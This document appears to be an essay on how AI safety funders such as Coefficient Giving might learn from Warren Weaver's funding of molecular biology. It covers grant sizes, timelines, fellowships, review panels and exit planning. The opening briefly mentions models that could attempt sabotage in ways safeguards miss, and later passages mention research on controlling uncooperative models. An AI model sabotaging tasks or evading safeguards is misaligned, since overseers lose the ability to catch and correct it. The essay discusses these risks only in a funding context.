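The most important difference is probably that success is harder to test in AI safety. Chemists refuted Dorothy Wrinch's theory of proteins within three years, but a method of aligning AI might work on every existing model and fail on a more capable one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that, without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably distinguishes real solutions from fake ones. This is too pessimistic for some parts of the field. For example, researchers can ask a model to sabotage a task and count how often a safeguard catches it. But they can't be sure that a future model would attempt sabotage in the same way.

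Outside criticism may also be weaker in AI safety than it was in Weaver's programme, where crystallographers and chemists who did not depend on Wrinch examined her theory. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, young AI safety researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field's own community. Conventional journals are too slow to keep up with new models, so publishing this way helps researchers stay current, but it removes a check by outsiders.

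The cost of entering AI safety research varies widely. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by November 2026, an average of about $7,200. But an experiment on a leading company's newest model may need computing power and access that no small grant can buy. Weaver could pay for a cyclotron and let several departments use it. Coefficient can pay for computers, but the most important instruments in AI safety are the models, which belong to companies that also compete with Coefficient for staff.

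The Depression also helped Weaver, because some physicists turned to biology when work in physics was scarce. AI researchers in 2026, by contrast, have many lucrative offers. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that some recruits think they could do as much good on a company's safety team, where they might earn millions of dollars a year. He does not expect to match such pay. Part of a larger safety budget will therefore go to higher salaries for people who might have done similar work anyway.

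### The time available

In Beadle's Nobel count, the prize came on average more than nineteen years after the foundation's first support. At that pace, a grant made in 2026 would lead to a prize in about 2045. The time from support to discovery is a better guide. It was about ten years in a few of the cases, which would mean a discovery in about 2036.

OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A young scientist who started a fellowship in late 2026 might barely have finished it by then. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical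 occupation. Weaver's whole programme, from the first grants to the double helix, would fit within that schedule.

The two dates refer to different things, and a company's target is not a neutral forecast. Safety research would also remain useful after 2028, and an automated researcher might do some of it, if people could check its work. But a funder that thinks the earlier date is plausible has to value quick results much more than Weaver did. Robert Corey's measurements of small crystals, which began in 1937 and led to the protein helix in 1951, would be a poor investment if only two years remained.

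One team at Coefficient, under Claire Zabel, plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others work by subject and allow for different dates. Weaver's case supports the other teams' planning far better than Zabel's, because he never had to meet a deadline.

### A narrow theme and many laboratories

Like Weaver, Coefficient Giving spread its grants within one field across many recipients in 2025. It reports that its technical safety team gave $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024, through more than 200 grants. The average grant was below $800,000.

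In 2026 Coefficient began to make much larger grants. It approved $160 million, more than the technical team gave in all of 2025, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops safeguards against uncooperative models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Kairos, which brings new people into the field, has received $50 million over two years. These amounts total at least $348 million.

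Weaver also made some large grants, such as the Chicago endowment of 1938. But he gave that endowment after several years of smaller grants to the same programme, whereas Resolution is new. Irving's research record partly makes up for the lack of earlier grants, though Wendell Stanley's difficulties at Berkeley show that a distinguished scientist may fail to build an organisation.

An AI safety funder would face a serious problem in copying Weaver's narrow theme. Physical and chemical methods were useful on almost any living material, so his choice left biologists free to work on hundreds of questions. AI safety has no comparable set of methods that everyone expects to work. Berger writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and so funds a range of approaches. If the funder of half the field chose one approach, researchers working on the others might lose their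 only funder. Mason's cuts were less dangerous because physicists and geologists had other employers.

The case therefore supports specialising only when the theme is broad. A funder can reasonably specialise in AI safety as a whole and expect each grant to bear on it, but Weaver's success is not a reason to spend most of its money on interpretability or any other single branch.

### One large centre or many projects

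How widely a funder should spread its money depends on how returns change with scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has $100 million to divide between one research centre and project grants of $1 million each, and that every project produces one useful result.

Under the first assumption, the centre has diminishing returns. With c million dollars, it produces 5√c results, so its first few million produce more than the same money spent on projects, but its last few produce much less. Under the second assumption, the centre produces nothing until it has $50 million, enough for the team and computers to run an experiment that nobody else can. That experiment is worth 120 ordinary results, and each million beyond the first $50 million adds half a result.

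| Centre | Projects | Total with diminishing returns | Total with a $50 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | 100 | 100 |
| $25 million | $75 million | 100 | 75 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 85 | 170 |
| $100 million | $0 | 50 | 145 |

Giving everything to the centre is never the best choice. If returns diminish, the ideal centre would cost only about $6 million. If there is a threshold, the funder should give the centre exactly enough to reach it and spend the rest on projects. Giving the centre $25 million is then the worst choice, because it takes money from projects without making the large experiment possible.

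The funder probably doesn't know which assumption is right. Compared with funding projects alone, an even split gains 70 results if there is a threshold and loses 15 if returns diminish, so it is the better choice if the chance of a threshold is more than about 18 per cent. If the large experiment were worth only 60 results, that chance would have to be more than about 60 per cent. If the threshold were $60 million, an even split would produce only the 50 results from the projects.

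Whether to fund a large centre therefore depends largely on whether someone can name the experiment it would make possible and what that experiment would cost. Weaver had good examples, such as a machine for measuring the weight of a protein. In AI safety, training or testing very large models might qualify. Higher salaries and more staff would not, unless the team needs a minimum size to do anything useful. A funder can also reduce the risk by paying in stages, as Weaver did with Pauling, though there would not be time for this if the short forecasts for advanced AI are right.

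### Techniques and the people who carry them

Weaver's best claim to have sped up biology rests on the instruments and fellowships he funded, and Coefficient Giving has a similar record. Coefficient lists Cybench among the projects it has supported. Percy Liang at Stanford University developed this set of tests to measure how dangerous a model could be in a cyberattack, and evaluators now use it to test new models before companies release them. Redwood's research on controlling uncooperative models has spread to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

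The closest parallel to the Rockefeller fellowships is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient gave MATS its first grant to the programme, $250,000, in 2019, when MATS was a side project of some Stanford students. The programme's first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its former scholars work full-time in AI safety and security.

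That figure doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway. MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so its participants were already able and committed. It could estimate this better by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, much as economists did with doctors who applied for research training during the Vietnam War. This would cost little compared with the programme's budget.

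A more fundamental problem is that safety techniques can make AI more powerful. *AI as a science* argues that most research that helps people direct an AI probably also helps them build a more capable one, and raises the concern that the second use will come first. Weaver had no such worry about the ultracentrifuge. The researchers a funder trains can also join companies, where they may improve safety but may also speed up development. The number of techniques adopted or researchers trained is therefore a weaker sign of success than it was in biology.

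AI techniques don't last as long, either. An ultracentrifuge remained useful for years, whereas a test of AI models stops being informative once the models pass it. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, was struggling to continue its measurements in early 2026 because the models were completing nearly all its tasks. A funder has to keep paying for new tests, and should favour people who can build them over an organisation that maintains an existing test.

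### Officers or panels

Coefficient Giving now relies on individual judgement even more than Weaver did. His trustees had to approve a grant, although they knew little about the alternatives. According to Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigates it. Coefficient took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

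Expert officers can act quickly and back people whom a committee would find too unusual, but they are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that for a year or two the programme had been short of staff to judge proposals, partly because technical experts were hard to hire. The few officers who are hired also have great power. A contributor to a *Criticism thread* about the funder complained that one grantmaker could block work that a highly respected alignment researcher considered extremely valuable.

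Panels have problems too in a small field, where most people who understand a proposal either receive money from the same funder or work for an AI company. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on controversial grants. One was FAR.AI, which counts the fund among its main supporters. The fund's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, conceded that the year's process had caused confusion, delays and complaints from some evaluators.

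Several independent teams of officers may be better than either one team or a panel. If each team has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting a good project, five teams deciding independently would all reject it only about once in a hundred times. But having more teams also makes it more likely that a harmful project is funded, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so rises to 23 per cent with five teams and 54 per cent with fifteen.

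Real funders share advisers and beliefs, so both effects would be smaller. Lewars thinks that a few large funders who consult each other would avoid most of the danger, and points out that a single funder can make a harmful grant with nobody to dissuade it. For ordinary research, where a bad grant mainly wastes money, more independent officers seem clearly better. Funders should jointly review a project that could spread a dangerous capability before any of them supports it.

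### Would researchers follow the money?

Simon Flexner objected in 1934 that large grants would tempt researchers away from their real interests, and his objection applies strongly to AI safety. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found new safety organisations and lists initiatives Coefficient wants to fund. Manifund gives the available sums as $200,000 to more than $200 million. Such a list can help founders find neglected work, but it can also produce the sudden "zeal" for a foundation's chosen subject that Raymond Fosdick predicted.

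Money can distort a field even if everyone in it is sincere. *The Field of AI Alignment* imagines two researchers. Alice tries a hard problem, makes no progress, and gives up or loses her funding. Bob chooses an easier problem and produces tangible results, so his funders renew his grant, although his work does nothing to solve the main problem. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. A funder in a hurry for visible results would make this effect worse, though the example is invented and assumes that outsiders can tell which problems matter.

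Berger is aware of the danger. He warns against the trap of a "strategic funder" that treats grantees almost like subcontractors, and he values a willingness to fund good proposals that don't fit the funder's own plans. This resembles the promise of vigilance with which Fosdick answered Flexner. More concrete safeguards would include:

- **Money that the main funder does not direct.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve quick grants. Coefficient could pay for a similar scheme and agree not to influence the choices.
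- **Long grants without a fixed project.** Weaver's flexible awards of the early 1950s let scientists change direction, so they had less reason to disguise their real interests.
- **Outside judges of finished work.** Specialists in computer security or statistics who neither receive nor want the funder's money could assess a sample of results, including those from projects it turned down.
- **A record of changed proposals.** Pauling's letters show how his plans changed while he was negotiating with Weaver. If officers kept each applicant's first idea, an independent researcher could later measure how often the funder had altered it, and whether the new subject turned out better.

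The last of these would both test Flexner's objection and guard against it. Pauling's change of subject turned out very well, so a funder shouldn't try to eliminate its influence altogether. It should worry if applicants nearly always move towards its list and rarely persuade it to add something new.

### Planning the exit

Weaver could leave molecular biology in the 1950s because public agencies were by then funding it with far more money. Coefficient thinks a wave of new donors may be coming and says it is expanding organisations now so that they can use the money well. Lewars puts the potential windfall from shareholders in the AI company Anthropic at more than $37 billion. But an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that every large funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

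Smaller funders have proved unreliable. The Long-Term Future Fund, which once made 100 to 200 grants a year, closed in August 2026, and a smaller fund took its place. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, appears to be closing a fund of more than $10 million. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems not to have carried out the plan. Good Ventures itself has withdrawn from several smaller causes, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

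The likely successors also differ from the National Institutes of Health, which did not profit from the outcome of research on proteins. The OpenAI Foundation and many potential Anthropic donors own shares in companies whose products safety researchers may need to criticise. Coefficient has tried to avoid this conflict in its own investments. In October 2026 it said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to a malaria charity. It can't impose this policy on whoever replaces it.

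Announcing a departure could itself cause harm if staff left before a new funder appeared. But preparing for an exit is useful even if it never comes, because a grantee that can survive without Coefficient is freer to disagree with it. This benefit remains even though the short forecasts make an exit seem irrelevant to some funders, who would rather spend everything while it can still affect the outcome. Weaver's last large grant to Caltech is a workable model. It provided enough money for a long period, on condition that the institute raised an equal sum elsewhere. Coefficient has already offered some grantees matching funds on equal terms. It could make this standard for its largest grants, except for work that other donors avoid, and require part of the matching money to come from people with no stake in an AI company.
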